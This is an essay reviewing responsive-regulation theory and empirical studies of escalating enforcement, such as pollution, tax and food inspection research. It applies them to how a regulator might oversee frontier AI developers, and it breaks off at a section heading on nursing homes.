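Tombs and Whyte (2010), in *A deadly consensus*, base this charge on the record of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law. They argue that Braithwaite's approach, like several others, assumes that most companies obey the law voluntarily and only a few need watching. This assumption suits a government that wants to cut inspections. In practice, they say, such agencies rely on persuasion, and nobody encourages them to back it with the threat of punishment.

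In 2005 the Hampton Review, set up by the British Treasury, called for cutting inspections by up to a third. Between 2003 and 2008 the Health and Safety Executive lost 12 percent of its frontline inspectors. Its prosecutions halved between 1999/2000 and 2007/08. Improvement notices, which order an employer to fix a problem but let work continue, fell by 44 percent in the five years after 2002/03. Investigations of major injuries fell by 43 percent between 2001/02 and 2006/07.

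The fall in prosecutions would prove little on its own, since a successful pyramid should lead to fewer prosecutions. But milder responses also fell, as did the inspections and investigations that the agency could have used to check whether employers were complying. Tombs and Whyte do not claim an exact causal link between particular policies and these declines. They also consider the injury statistics too flawed to show whether more workers got hurt.

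It is unclear how much of this to blame on responsive regulation. Britain's system of workplace self-regulation came from a 1972 committee report, twenty years before Ayres and Braithwaite's book, and the Hampton Review justified its cuts by arguing that inspections should target risky firms. Ayres and Braithwaite had warned that removing the most severe sanctions from the pyramid would leave less room for persuasion. Even so, in *Transcending the deregulation debate?*, Tombs and Whyte (2013) see a "logical affinity" between responsive regulation and deregulation.

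"Logical" is too strong, because the theory depends on a credible threat of severe penalties at the top of the pyramid. The charge works better as a prediction about politics. A government can adopt the base immediately, because persuasion is cheap and pleases the industry, and postpone the severe powers, which cost money and make enemies. It could easily do this with frontier AI developers by asking for safety frameworks and regular meetings and leaving the penalties for later. Half a dozen companies need few inspectors, so money should be less of an obstacle than in British workplaces, but a lack of political will might be a bigger one. A legislature that wanted to avoid the British outcome could fund the regulator's lawyers and enact its strongest powers before the regulator starts meeting with developers.

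Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, offers another explanation of how the theory narrowed. The pyramid appealed to officials because it gave theoretical support for the professional autonomy they wanted. It appealed to scholars as a practical way to improve regulation when many people preferred to keep politics out of economic regulation. As a result, scholars reduced the theory to its pyramid and neglected the questions about regulating capitalist economies that had been central to Ayres and Braithwaite's work.

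An enforcement pyramid can help an official decide how to respond when an AI developer breaks its own safety framework, but it can't determine how much risk a private company may impose on the public. If developers write the frameworks and the regulator only enforces them, every company could comply and still expose the public to a level of risk that no legislature approved.

Braithwaite agrees that the pyramid is not the most important part of the theory. Braithwaite's online summary of the theory lists *The Essence of Responsive Regulation* (2011) as the essay that explains why flexible listening is more fundamental. The abstract of a lecture with the same title, in UBC's *Fasken Visiting Scholar Lecture* (2010), compares regulators to parents, who can do well by following simple rules of thumb, and offers a dozen such rules for regulation. This restatement answers the objection that the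 theory is too narrow, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a regulator that starts with a fine and one that starts with a conversation could both claim to have listened and responded flexibly.

### Really responsive regulation

Under the pyramid approach, a regulator reacts mainly to how a firm responds to enforcement. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that it must also respond to the firm's culture and outlook, the institutions around the regulator, how its tools interact, its own performance, and changes in any of these.

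Their main example is sea fishing in England. The quota system relied on fishing crews to report their own catches, and many underreported or misdescribed them. Inspectors could check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings. The National Audit Office found the number of undetected violations "impossible to determine". An agency in this position could escalate sanctions correctly against every crew it caught and still not know whether it was protecting fish stocks.

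An AI regulator that relied on developers' own test results would have a similar problem. Baldwin and Black also want agencies to measure the gap between complying with the rules and achieving their purpose. A developer might pass every required test while the real danger came from an ability nobody had thought to test.

Enforcement tools can interfere with each other, as when prosecutions discourage tips. Signals can also get lost when several agencies enforce overlapping rules. Baldwin and Black point out that competition or industry culture often influences a company more than its regulator does. A developer that fears its rivals more than any fine may not respond to escalation. Regulators might then do better to impose the same safety delay on every developer at once, so that none gains by skipping it.

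In Ayres and Braithwaite's second pyramid, the state moves a whole industry from self-regulation toward command regulation. Baldwin and Black object that this pyramid, which might seem to deal with change, doesn't explain how the state would assess the need to escalate.

A defender could fit most of these points into a broad reading of "responsive", but would have more trouble showing that an agency could follow the advice. Baldwin and Black's framework is a grid of thirty boxes, each containing questions about a task such as detecting violations or modifying the agency's approach. They acknowledge the concern that agencies may lack the time and money for this much analysis. That concern is weaker for frontier AI, because an agency supervising six companies can study each one closely.

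Close study could also let the regulator skip persuasion with a developer that has repeatedly ignored it. Baldwin and Black think that matching the response to the type of firm is more efficient than always starting at the base, at least where the analysis takes few resources. But they cite research that casts doubt on whether the types are distinct, and in his own fieldwork Braithwaite found managers who behaved differently from month to month. A developer could also easily keep its good reputation after the staff who earned it have left.

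### Punishing the attitude instead of the offense

The legal scholar Karen Yeung objects that the pyramid puts effective compliance ahead of constitutional values. As Baldwin and Black summarize the argument, the regulator's response depends on whether a firm cooperates, regardless of how serious its offense is. A firm that causes widespread harm can get mild treatment if it cooperates, while a firm that refuses to cooperate gets severe treatment for a minor violation. This conflicts with proportionality, the principle that a penalty should fit the offense, and with equal treatment, because two firms can receive different penalties for the same violation.

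Suppose two AI developers release models without completing the same required test. One admits the violation and runs the test. The other argues that the regulator has misread the statute and goes to court. If the regulator escalates against the second developer, it partly punishes the company for using a legal right and gives an advantage to a direct competitor that committed the same violation.

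Westerman (2013), in *Pyramids and the value of generality*, argues that general law is compatible with differentiated enforcement. For example, "any firm that ignores a warning for thirty days will pay a fine" is a general rule, even though its results differ between firms. But Westerman adds that the value of generality depends on rules giving people reasons to act. If developers come to see a written rule as the regulator's opening offer in a negotiation, it no longer gives them much reason to comply.

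To account for both seriousness and attitude, the law could set a minimum and maximum response for each violation based on the harm it might cause. The response within that range would depend on the developer's conduct. Defying a formal order could be a separate offense, so that a stubborn developer would face a heavier penalty for something it did rather than for its tone. A good-faith appeal would not count as defiance, but the regulator would need the power to keep urgent safety measures in force until the court decided, so that developers could not use appeals to delay them.

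Baldwin and Black warn that guidelines of this kind can burden an agency with bureaucracy and settle important policies without much democratic scrutiny. But doing without them is also risky. In *Responsive Regulation, Risk, and Rules*, Freedman (2011) argues that responsive tax enforcement needs legal structures and administrative safeguards, because without them people won't see it as fair and it will fail.

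Braithwaite's own political philosophy supports much of this objection. Braithwaite (2015) judges a regulator above all by whether it increases freedom and reduces domination. The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover failed this test when it investigated the sex lives of presidents and civil rights campaigners. An agency that used safety law to punish an AI developer for its politics would also fail, even if its threats worked. But the test is too general to protect a company facing suspension, which would also need written reasons and a right of appeal.

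Outsiders can notice unequal treatment more easily when they have only six developers' records to compare. But with so few developers, the regulator will rarely have two similar cases, so it can nearly always cite some difference to justify treating them unequally.

### When punishment costs the law its support

To persuade a manager, an inspector has to appeal to something the manager believes. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* (Gezelius, 2019) therefore argues that tit-for-tat works best when the law corresponds to public morality. People need to support what the law requires, accept the legislator's authority to require it, and agree with who the law holds guilty. Otherwise, a penalty can look like force used against someone who did nothing wrong, so each misjudged escalation could weaken the moral support that makes persuasion possible.

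The argument is a hypothesis that draws on earlier studies of compliance, and it applies unevenly to AI. Staff at a developer may strongly support a rule against releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, but see no moral point in a rule about counting computing operations. If a model causes harm that nobody at the company foresaw, a court might find the company guilty while its engineers feel innocent. An American developer might accept safety rules from its own government and resent the same rules from a foreign one. Gezelius wants regulators to build a lasting capacity to bring law and morality closer together, and says this demands more competent inspectors. For AI, inspectors would need to be able to convince an engineer that a test is worth running.

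Braithwaite has conceded that a more severe sanction at the top can make a pyramid work worse. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite, 2014) considers research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and colleagues on resistance to governments. Braithwaite had always meant the theory to cover such conflicts as well as business, and had applied it to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Chenoweth and colleagues found that nonviolent movements were twice as likely to succeed as armed ones, and that having a violent wing made a nonviolent movement less effective. The "benign big gun" theory, which holds that severe powers at the top strengthen persuasion at the base, implies that a protest movement should do better when it can escalate to armed struggle. Braithwaite accepts that the findings refute it as a general theory.

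Revoking a license isn't violent, so the concession doesn't directly apply to business regulation. But it means nobody can assume that harsher sanctions at the top of the pyramid produce more cooperation. An attempt to shut down a popular AI developer might turn its staff, customers and political allies against the regulator, and other developers might then feel safer resisting.

### Violations that nobody can undo

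Starting with persuasion gives a firm time to respond, but Baldwin and Black object that when risks are potentially catastrophic, climbing the pyramid one level at a time may not be feasible, and the regulator may need to go straight to the higher levels. In the game model, the losses from one round of misplaced trust could likewise exceed the gains from years of cooperation.

The problem also arises with developers that want to comply. A willing developer may misunderstand its own system or need a month to repair it. If its security is weak, thieves could steal a dangerous model while its managers are cooperating fully with the regulator.

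Responsive regulation allows regulators to start with measures stronger than persuasion. Braithwaite describes a presumption in favor of the lower levels until they fail, and evidence can override a presumption. But "until they fail" is poor guidance when the failure could itself be the catastrophe. Regulatory Frontlines' blog post *Responsive regulation (2)* offers a more useful formula, advising regulators to seek compliance through the least intrusive response "possible and acceptable". Persuasion alone doesn't qualify if the danger of waiting is unacceptable. A later post in the series, *Responsive Regulation (5)* (2020), treats the pyramid as just one of many ways to apply the theory's central rule of thumb.

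Braithwaite's 2002 refinement of the theory, which Baldwin and Black describe, helps less. The regulator still starts by negotiating, then keeps negotiating with virtuous firms, deters calculating ones, and revokes the licenses of irrational or incompetent ones. This allows for well-meaning developers that can't control their models, since they would count as incompetent. But the regulator's response depends on the kind of firm, and a regulator of catastrophic risks also has to consider how dangerous the violation is.

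One way to do so is to compare the total expected cost of each opening response,

C + πH,

where C is the cost of the response, including any cooperation it destroys, π is the chance of a disaster that remains while the developer fixes the problem, and H is the harm a disaster would do.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model already in use lacks a required safeguard, the developer needs 30 days to add it, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. Persuasion costs almost nothing but leaves the whole risk in place until then. Disabling the most dangerous functions costs $20 million and halves the risk. Withdrawing the model costs the developer and its customers $2 billion and removes the risk.

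| Chance of disaster in 30 days if the model stays in full use | Persuasion only | Switch off some functions | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | $20.5 million | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $70 million | $2 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $5.02 billion | $2 billion |

Persuasion has the lowest expected cost in the top row, switching off functions in the middle row, and withdrawal in the bottom row. So the possibility of a trillion-dollar disaster doesn't always justify a severe response. The developer's attitude matters only if it affects the chance of disaster, for example because a hostile company would take longer to make the repair. Revoking the company's license would cost far more than withdrawing one model, and would be worth it only if the company's other models or its general conduct were also dangerous. Acting before a release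 also costs less, because no customers depend on the model yet.

By the same reasoning, a regulator should usually start with a reminder when a developer of dangerous models files late. If the company filed late to hide a failed test, the regulator has good evidence of a higher risk and can start higher up the pyramid.

Nobody knows these probabilities. An official could justify almost any order by multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous harm, and a developer could argue against every order by guessing lower. A legislature can limit this argument by deciding in advance what triggers an order. American banking law, for example, specifies what the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation should do when a bank's capital falls to particular levels. Baldwin and Black cite this law to show how legislatures can limit an agency's discretion. That may be an advantage for catastrophic risks,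 because it keeps officials from giving a friendly company another chance.

Triggers for AI developers might include a failed test for dangerous capabilities or the theft of a model. They would be less reliable than a bank's capital level, since the tests are newer and may miss new kinds of danger. Risk-based regulation, in which agencies target the firms they assess as riskiest, has a similar weakness. Baldwin and Black warn that it tends to focus on familiar risks, and Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, call for a more nuanced version. So the triggers should set a minimum response and leave officials free to do more.

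The emergency order in ARI's proposal would let officials start near the top of the pyramid, but only a court could extend it past 72 hours. In the bottom row of the table, withdrawal is clearly the best response, yet a judge might not consider a 1 percent chance of disaster imminent enough to extend the order. The developer could then redeploy the model with 27 days of repairs still to do.

A regulator can open with a strong response without punishing the developer. In the original pyramid, suspension comes late, so it implies that the firm has behaved badly. A regulator of catastrophic risks could halt a model on the first day without blaming anyone and work with the developer to fix the problem. This combination has some precedent. The "benign big guns" in the Australian survey included drug and motor vehicle regulators that could keep a product off the market after its maker had spent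 heavily to develop it.

Even a blameless halt would discourage cooperation, because regulators of AI would depend on developers to report near misses. If each report could take a product off the market for a month, developers would probably report fewer near misses. The regulator could keep halts short, waive fines for prompt reports, and punish concealment heavily, but a developer that expected to lose $2 billion by reporting would still be tempted to keep quiet.

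## Experiments and statistical studies of escalating enforcement

Most of the research that measures escalation comes from economists who study pollution and taxes. They have tested whether penalties should rise with a firm's record far more than they have tested persuasion. Much of this work began with a puzzle about the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), described in the paper *Regulatory dealing*. The agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms still complied a good part of the time.

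### Sorting firms by their record

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in which the agency sorts firms into two groups. It inspects the lenient group rarely and charges small fines, and it inspects the strict group often and charges larger ones. If an inspector finds a violation at a firm in the lenient group, the agency moves that firm to the strict group. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has some chance of returning to the lenient group.

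Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In the lenient group, the chance of inspection is 20 percent and the fine is $50. In the strict group, they are 50 percent and $300. Each round has a 90 percent chance of leading to another. If complying costs $200 a round, a firm that considered only the current round would never comply, because the expected fine is only $150 even in the strict group.

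But complying is also how a firm leaves the strict group. If the agency releases 90 percent of the firms that pass an inspection there, one round of compliance brings a 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 percent chance of release. A firm that always violates can expect to pay $1,500 in present and future fines in the strict group and $1,000 in the lenient one, so release is worth $500. The chance of release next round is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × $500 = $202.50. Complying also avoids a $150 fine now, so the firm should comply in the strict group as long as that costs less than about $352. Economists call this extra incentive "leverage". If the agency releases only 10 percent of the firms that pass, the limit falls to about $172, and the firm with a compliance cost of $200 keeps violating.

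Quick release gives firms a reason to comply in the strict group, but the firm violates again as soon as it returns to the lenient group. It spends 69 percent of rounds there and breaks the rules in every one. A firm whose cost was only $100 would comply more under slow release. It complies in the strict group either way, and slow release would cut its violations from 69 percent of rounds to 20 percent.

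One variation adds a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that this can cut violations dramatically, but only if inspectors never make mistakes. If inspectors sometimes record a violation that didn't happen, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and the agency has to inspect all of them in every round.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's result also depends heavily on all firms being identical and on the agency knowing their compliance costs, and that it may not hold when the agency is uncertain about those costs. *Regulatory dealing* explains the EPA puzzle differently, as an agency tolerating some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator might, for example, overlook a developer's late paperwork if the developer agrees to delay a risky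 release. To an outsider, this would look much like the base of an enforcement pyramid. Gentle enforcement alongside decent compliance is therefore poor evidence that the threat of escalation causes the compliance.

### Tests on students

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) compared Harrington's scheme, random audits, and a scheme that Friesen had designed to need as few inspections as possible in a laboratory experiment. In Friesen's scheme, the agency never inspects the lenient group and moves firms out of it at random. Neither targeted scheme was better on every measure. According to Cason and Gangadharan, Friesen's needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Under Harrington's scheme, participants complied 12 percent of the time in the lenient group and 75 percent of the time in the strict one.

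Cason and Gangadharan then had 114 undergraduates at Purdue University each make 61 choices to comply or violate, under seven combinations of compliance cost and release rate. The table gives the share of choices in the strict group that were violations, with the model's prediction in parentheses.

| Cost of complying | Agency releases 90% of firms that pass | Agency releases 10% of firms that pass |
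|---|---|---|
| $7 | 15% (0%) | Not tested |
| $100 | 18% (0%) | 22% (0%) |
| $200 | 37% (0%) | 49% (100%) |
| $375 | 64% (100%) | 81% (100%) |

The students responded to the incentives, but much less sharply than the model predicts. They violated more when complying cost more, and less when passing an inspection was likely to move them out of the strict group. In all seven conditions, they violated more in the lenient group than in the strict one. Cason and Gangadharan found that the choices were consistent with people usually picking the more profitable option and making fewer mistakes when mistakes are expensive. Risk aversion did not explain the choices.

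The threat produced some compliance even when violating was cheaper. Students in the quick-release condition complied 36 percent of the time when complying cost $375, more than twice the expected fine. But 15 percent of choices were violations even when complying cost next to nothing. The largest fine was worth 20 US cents, and a company with a legal department should make fewer careless mistakes than a student playing for such small stakes. Still, a regulator that can't tolerate even one violation shouldn't expect good incentives to bring the rate to zero.

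Cason and Gangadharan also describe an earlier tax experiment by James Alm and colleagues, which compared two ways of auditing people after they were caught cheating. Some faced certain audits of their next returns, and others faced audits of their previous ones. Auditing future returns worked less well, because people could cheat until the first audit and then report honestly for two periods. Audits of previous returns would also cover the earlier cheating. Pollution agencies usually can't check past conduct this way, since nobody can measure last year's emissions. An AI regulator might be able to, if the law required developers to keep their test results and training logs. One discovered violation could then lead to a review of every recent release.

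### Escalation under the Clean Air Act

Some real agencies behave roughly as Harrington described. Cason and Gangadharan cite Eric Helland's study of American pulp and paper mills, in which regulators inspected mills more often for one or two quarters after catching them in a violation. In Heather Eckert's data on Canadian petroleum storage sites, inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

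The largest study, *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), covers 107,705 American industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA and state agencies classed each plant as in compliance, a regular violator or a high priority violator. They reserved high priority status for serious or repeated violations, and a plant could leave it only by resolving every outstanding violation, including minor ones that would never have put it there.

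Blundell and colleagues give the example of a Texas oil refinery. In 2011, workers closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak made the refinery a high priority violator. The next year it had another small release, of a kind that had happened there before, and this time the regulator doubled the fine. The extra scrutiny continued until the refinery had made two investments in controlling and monitoring its pollution.

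Enforcement rose steeply, according to quarterly averages in a 2019 draft by Blundell and colleagues. The average fine includes quarters in which a plant paid nothing.

| Plant's status | Chance of an inspection | Chance of a fine | Average fine | Chance of a major pollution-control investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | 0.15% | $40 | Not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | 2.75% | $610 | 4.9% |
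| High priority violator | 39.6% | 11.9% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

More than 88 percent of plants never left compliance, and only 4.2 percent ever became high priority violators, a distribution that looks much like a pyramid. But plants with the worst status may also have committed the worst violations, so the table alone can't show that escalation improved plants' behavior.

To separate the two, the researchers needed to know how much each kind of enforcement cost a plant, which they inferred from when plants invested. They first used the records to estimate how likely a plant with a given history, industry and location was to face an inspection, a fine or a change of status. This let them calculate what a plant could expect to pay in future if it invested now and if it waited. If a plant invests when doing so would save it $300,000 in expected fines, but not when it would save $200,000, the investment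 must cost it about as much as a fine between those amounts. The full calculation also allows for the cost of inspections, further violations and high priority status itself.

Because plants differ, the researchers searched a large grid of possible costs for the mix of plants that best reproduced the data. Six types accounted for nearly 98 percent of plants. For the most common type, a major investment was as costly as a $450,000 fine and an inspection as costly as a $37,400 fine, while each quarter as a high priority violator added the equivalent of a $5,600 fine. A fine probably costs a plant more than its face value, because the plant also pays lawyers and suffers bad publicity. Other data put the average investment at $1.1 million, which would mean that each dollar of fines costs a plant about $2.40 in total.

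With these costs, the researchers could simulate other policies.

| Simulated policy | High priority violators | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | 30.8% | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Same fine for all violators, pollution unchanged | 2.8% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
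| Double fines for high priority violators | 1.0% | $360 | $1.48 million |
| Fines equal to the extra pollution damage | 1.7% | $55,240 | $1.32 million |

Without escalation, the same total in fines would allow 164 percent more pollution damage, and keeping pollution at its existing level would take fines 519 percent higher. Doubling the fines at the top would cut damage by only about 3 percent. On these estimates, penalizing repeat violators more heavily than first offenders matters a great deal, and the severity of the top penalty matters much less. This gives some support to a graded pyramid but little to the idea that a harsher maximum penalty brings more cooperation, although none of these plants faced anything comparable to losing a license.

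The last row of the table shows what regulators give up by escalating fines instead of setting them equal to the damage. Fines equal to the damage would more than halve the share of regular violators and cut pollution damage by about 14 percent, but they would be 173 times as high as existing fines. Blundell and colleagues explain that legal caps, bankruptcy law and political pressure limit what the EPA can charge, and that closing plants over small infractions would lose it public support. Escalation makes the most of limited fines by keeping penalties for first offenses low. That is sensible for ordinary air pollution, but a bad approach when a first violation could cause a catastrophe.

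The 164 percent figure is uncertain because the estimate of $4.04 million in damage has a standard error of $1.19 million. It also depends on how much plants' costs vary. In the 2019 draft, removing escalation raised damage by 167 percent when costs varied, but by only about 21 percent when the researchers assumed that every plant had the same costs. Escalation is useful when costs vary because the agency doesn't have to know each plant's costs. Plants with cheap repairs make them early, while penalties are low, and plants with expensive repairs wait until penalties are high enough to make repairs worthwhile.

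The simulations are also limited because they change the fines but keep the inspection policy fixed. The pollution figures come from a survey taken every three years, so the researchers had to use averages for each industry and status. The most important limitation for frontier AI is that the model treats violations as accidents. A plant in compliance makes no decisions, and one in violation decides only when to pay for repairs. The study therefore estimates how much escalation speeds up repairs, but not how well it deters a company that is considering breaking the rules on purpose.

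### Cooperation and inspectors' judgment

Scholz tested cooperative enforcement in 1991, using data on American states' enforcement of workplace safety law. Cooperation made enforcement more effective, but the people the law was meant to benefit opposed it. Their suspicion is understandable, because cooperation can look like capture. The finding is awkward for tripartism, because a public interest group with a seat in the negotiations may want to stop the cooperation that makes the negotiations work. The seat might instead reassure the group, since it could see what the agency was getting in return. AI safety campaigners could react in either way to a regulator that dealt gently with developers.

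A pyramid also depends on officials' judgment about whom to pursue. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a randomized experiment that measured the effect of that judgment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator to increase inspections at some plants, on condition that officials assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials had chosen themselves. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections reduced pollution three times as much when officials chose the targets as when the targets were chosen at random.

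The Gujarat experiment studied how regulators choose where to inspect and did not test escalating penalties. It counts against the view that a regulator should have as little discretion as possible to keep it honest. With half a dozen AI developers, examiners would inspect all of them, so discretion would matter mainly in choosing which models, tests and security systems to examine closely. The advantage of discretion could disappear if the examiners didn't understand the technology well enough to make that choice.

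### From factories to AI developers

Nobody could repeat the Clean Air Act study on frontier AI. Blundell and colleagues had 2.4 million quarterly observations from industries whose plants they thought had broadly comparable costs. Six developers with different products, finances and owners would provide almost no basis for statistical comparison. Escalation might also bring smaller gains in frontier AI. If it helps mainly because the agency doesn't know each firm's compliance costs, examiners who work inside a developer all year would need it less. But they might not be free to use what they learn. EPA policy, for example, requires officials to treat similar violators similarly and does not let them adjust penalties based on what they believe a plant's compliance costs are.

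The study also assumes that plants know how regulators are likely to respond and that the industry has settled into a stable pattern. Those assumptions are reasonable for a law that Congress last amended in 1990. A new AI regulator would have no record for developers to learn from, and its first few cases would serve as much to establish what it was willing to do as to address the violations.

Another difference is that inspections in the Purdue experiment always revealed whether the participant had complied. Kasper and Alm tested less reliable inspections in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*. Audits that were effective at finding undeclared income made people more honest afterward, while ineffective audits made them less honest. If the same holds for companies, a weak examination of an AI developer could be worse than none,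 because a developer that hid a failed safety test and saw the examiners miss it would know that it could do so again.

The fines in these studies are also tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue. Harrington's sorting scheme was meant for agencies that can't impose large fines, but it makes their fines more effective only to a limited extent. With the numbers from the laboratory experiment, an expected fine of $150 could deter as much as one of about $350. By the same ratio, an expected fine of $10 million would deter as much as one of about $23 million, which is far too little if delaying a release costs the developer $1 billion.

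None of these studies cleanly tests persuasion, the most distinctive part of responsive regulation. The students at Purdue dealt with a computer that never explained why a rule mattered. The Clean Air Act data record inspections, notices and fines, but not whether the inspector was friendly. *Certainty of Punishment* cites other research in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement styles reduced compliance with environmental law, and warns that small financial penalties can crowd out people's own wish to obey. This supports the principle of minimal sufficiency, but it doesn't show that a regulator should talk first and escalate later, because a regulator could be polite and still impose a substantial fine on the first day.

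An AI regulator could collect some of the missing evidence itself. There are few developers, but each files many reports and fixes many minor faults. For harmless lapses, such as a late form, the regulator could choose at random between a phone call and a formal warning, and record how long the developer took to respond. The same employees would often receive both, so one might affect how they reacted to the other. The results would at least come from AI developers, though they wouldn't apply directly to serious violations.

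## Surveys of inspectors and regulated firms

An agency can adopt the enforcement pyramid as official policy without its inspectors changing how they work, and if they do change, firms may not notice. Records of inspections and fines provide little evidence about either, so several researchers have surveyed inspectors and firms.

### Policy and practice

Many agencies claim to use responsive regulation. *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas* (Ivec and Braithwaite 2015), a review compiled at the Australian National University, lists tax offices, mine inspectorates, food authorities and Australia's gene technology regulator among them. Ivec and Braithwaite drew on the agencies' websites and public documents. They did not evaluate whether the applications succeeded, and found it difficult to tell whether an agency had put the principles into practice or merely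 endorsed them. They also included Britain's Hampton Review, which recommended fewer inspections. Their list is good evidence that the theory is popular, but not that regulators escalate enforcement in the way it prescribes.

Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen, a political scientist, and Christine Parker, a legal scholar, sent a questionnaire to large Australian businesses, and 999 replied between mid-2004 and mid-2005. Their paper, *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, examines how firms perceived the reactions and counter-reactions of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) over the course of an investigation.

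Nielsen and Parker tested two versions of responsive regulation, tit-for-tat and one based on restorative justice, which Braithwaite later added to the theory. The restorative version tries to resolve an offense through dialogue, so it depends more on the officials' manner. They found little evidence that tit-for-tat happened at all. Where it did, they found a little evidence that it improved firms' behavior, but not their attitudes. A restorative manner was associated with better attitudes, but not with better behavior.

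It is hard to tell why tit-for-tat was rare. Most firms may have given way at the first conversation, leaving the ACCC little reason to escalate. But company lawyers gave a different account. Allan Fels, who chaired the ACCC from 1995 to 2003, publicized its cases aggressively, and one lawyer told Parker that officials "lull you into a false sense of security and then they slam you". To that lawyer, the agency seemed to skip the middle of the pyramid.

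The link between officials' manner and managers' attitudes to the law is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same respondents described both. A manager who is still angry about an investigation will probably call the officials unfair and also express less respect for the law. That anger could produce the whole correlation even if the officials' manner had no effect.

Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, used the same survey to sort businesses by their opinion of the ACCC. Some found it threatening and others did not. Only a minority thought it was both strong and fair, as responsive regulation recommends, and those businesses had better attitudes to compliance and managed it better. But they also found that a company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. Well-run companies might both obey the law and find officials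 reasonable.

Selection is another problem, because agencies don't investigate firms at random. In the ACCC's *Regulator Performance Framework (RPF) business stakeholder survey report 2019* (2019), the enforcement staff got worse ratings than the rest of the agency. According to the report, this could be expected because the respondents had been under investigation. Low ratings may therefore reflect who answered more than how the officials behaved.

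### Inspectors who disagree

The Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority had made responsive regulation its official approach. Its motto was roughly "hard where necessary, soft where possible". Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk studied whether its inspectors could follow this approach. *'Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo'* (Mascini and van Wijk 2008) describes the first half of the study, in which van Wijk accompanied 17 inspectors to 106 businesses. Before each visit he asked what the inspector expected to find and planned to do, and afterward he asked how it had turned out.

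The inspectors disagreed about what kind of firms they were dealing with. Eight of the 17 thought bad firms outnumbered good ones, four thought the opposite, and three thought the numbers were about equal. In a training exercise, 23 inspectors judged the same written cases. For one case they proposed eleven different responses, from two warnings to more than €2,000 in fines. One team imposed a fine in 86 percent of cases and the other in 26 percent.

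The same split appeared during inspections. At a summer festival, one team repeatedly issued fines while the other advised stallholders on the opposite side of the site. The teams also disagreed about whether restaurants had to refrigerate Peking duck. The owner of one Chinese restaurant asked a visiting inspector which team he was from.

Inspectors who knew what they wanted to do often felt unable to do it. Some imposed fines that they expected to backfire, because they thought the rules required it. Others let violations go because they expected the office that processed fines to reject the evidence. In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) describe a similar case in a large American city. Inspectors thought that a nursing home with rodents and falsified records should probably close, but they settled for a weak response because a lawyer for another home had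 recently questioned them so harshly. Inspectors of frontier AI developers could face similar pressure, since those companies can afford many such lawyers.

More experience might not make inspectors agree. In earlier research on asylum decisions, Mascini found that experienced officials disagreed about an identical application as much as inexperienced ones did.

### Persuasion that felt like coercion

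Van Wijk also left a questionnaire at each business and found that owners often saw a visit quite differently from the inspector. One visit to a snack bar was almost cozy until the inspector imposed a fine for a temperature violation. The owner then ranted against the agency and the legal system. At a pancake restaurant, the inspector mostly explained things and gave a single warning, but the owner reported that the visit had damaged her relationship with the agency. At a fish restaurant, the inspector chatted amiably and made allowances for the circumstances, then mentioned a few small improvements and a smelly cold store. The owner said that fish just smells like that and complained that inspectors always found something to nag about.

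*Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and van Wijk, 2009) found that firms tend to perceive enforcement as more coercive than inspectors intend. It also concludes that many owners judged an inspector's whole visit by its most negative moment.

Inspectors also misread firms. One explained storage problems to a Turkish shopkeeper with many gestures, saw him nod, and left satisfied. Van Wijk returned the next day and found that the man spoke no Dutch and had understood none of the explanation.

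In the repeated game, an occasional mistake can start a cycle of retaliation. This is more likely when firms mostly err toward seeing hostility, as they did in the Dutch study. Mascini and van Wijk therefore suggest that an inspector might sometimes do better not to copy a firm's hostile behavior, though they admit that unwilling firms could exploit this. They also cite research by Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick in which the mere presence of a sanctioning system made people more calculating. If that holds for companies, a benign big gun could weaken goodwill even among firms that are never punished.

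The 2008 article gives examples rather than counts, and it doesn't track whether the owners complied. The snack bar owner, for example, may have hated the agency but still fixed the refrigerator.

### Nursing homes and their inspectors

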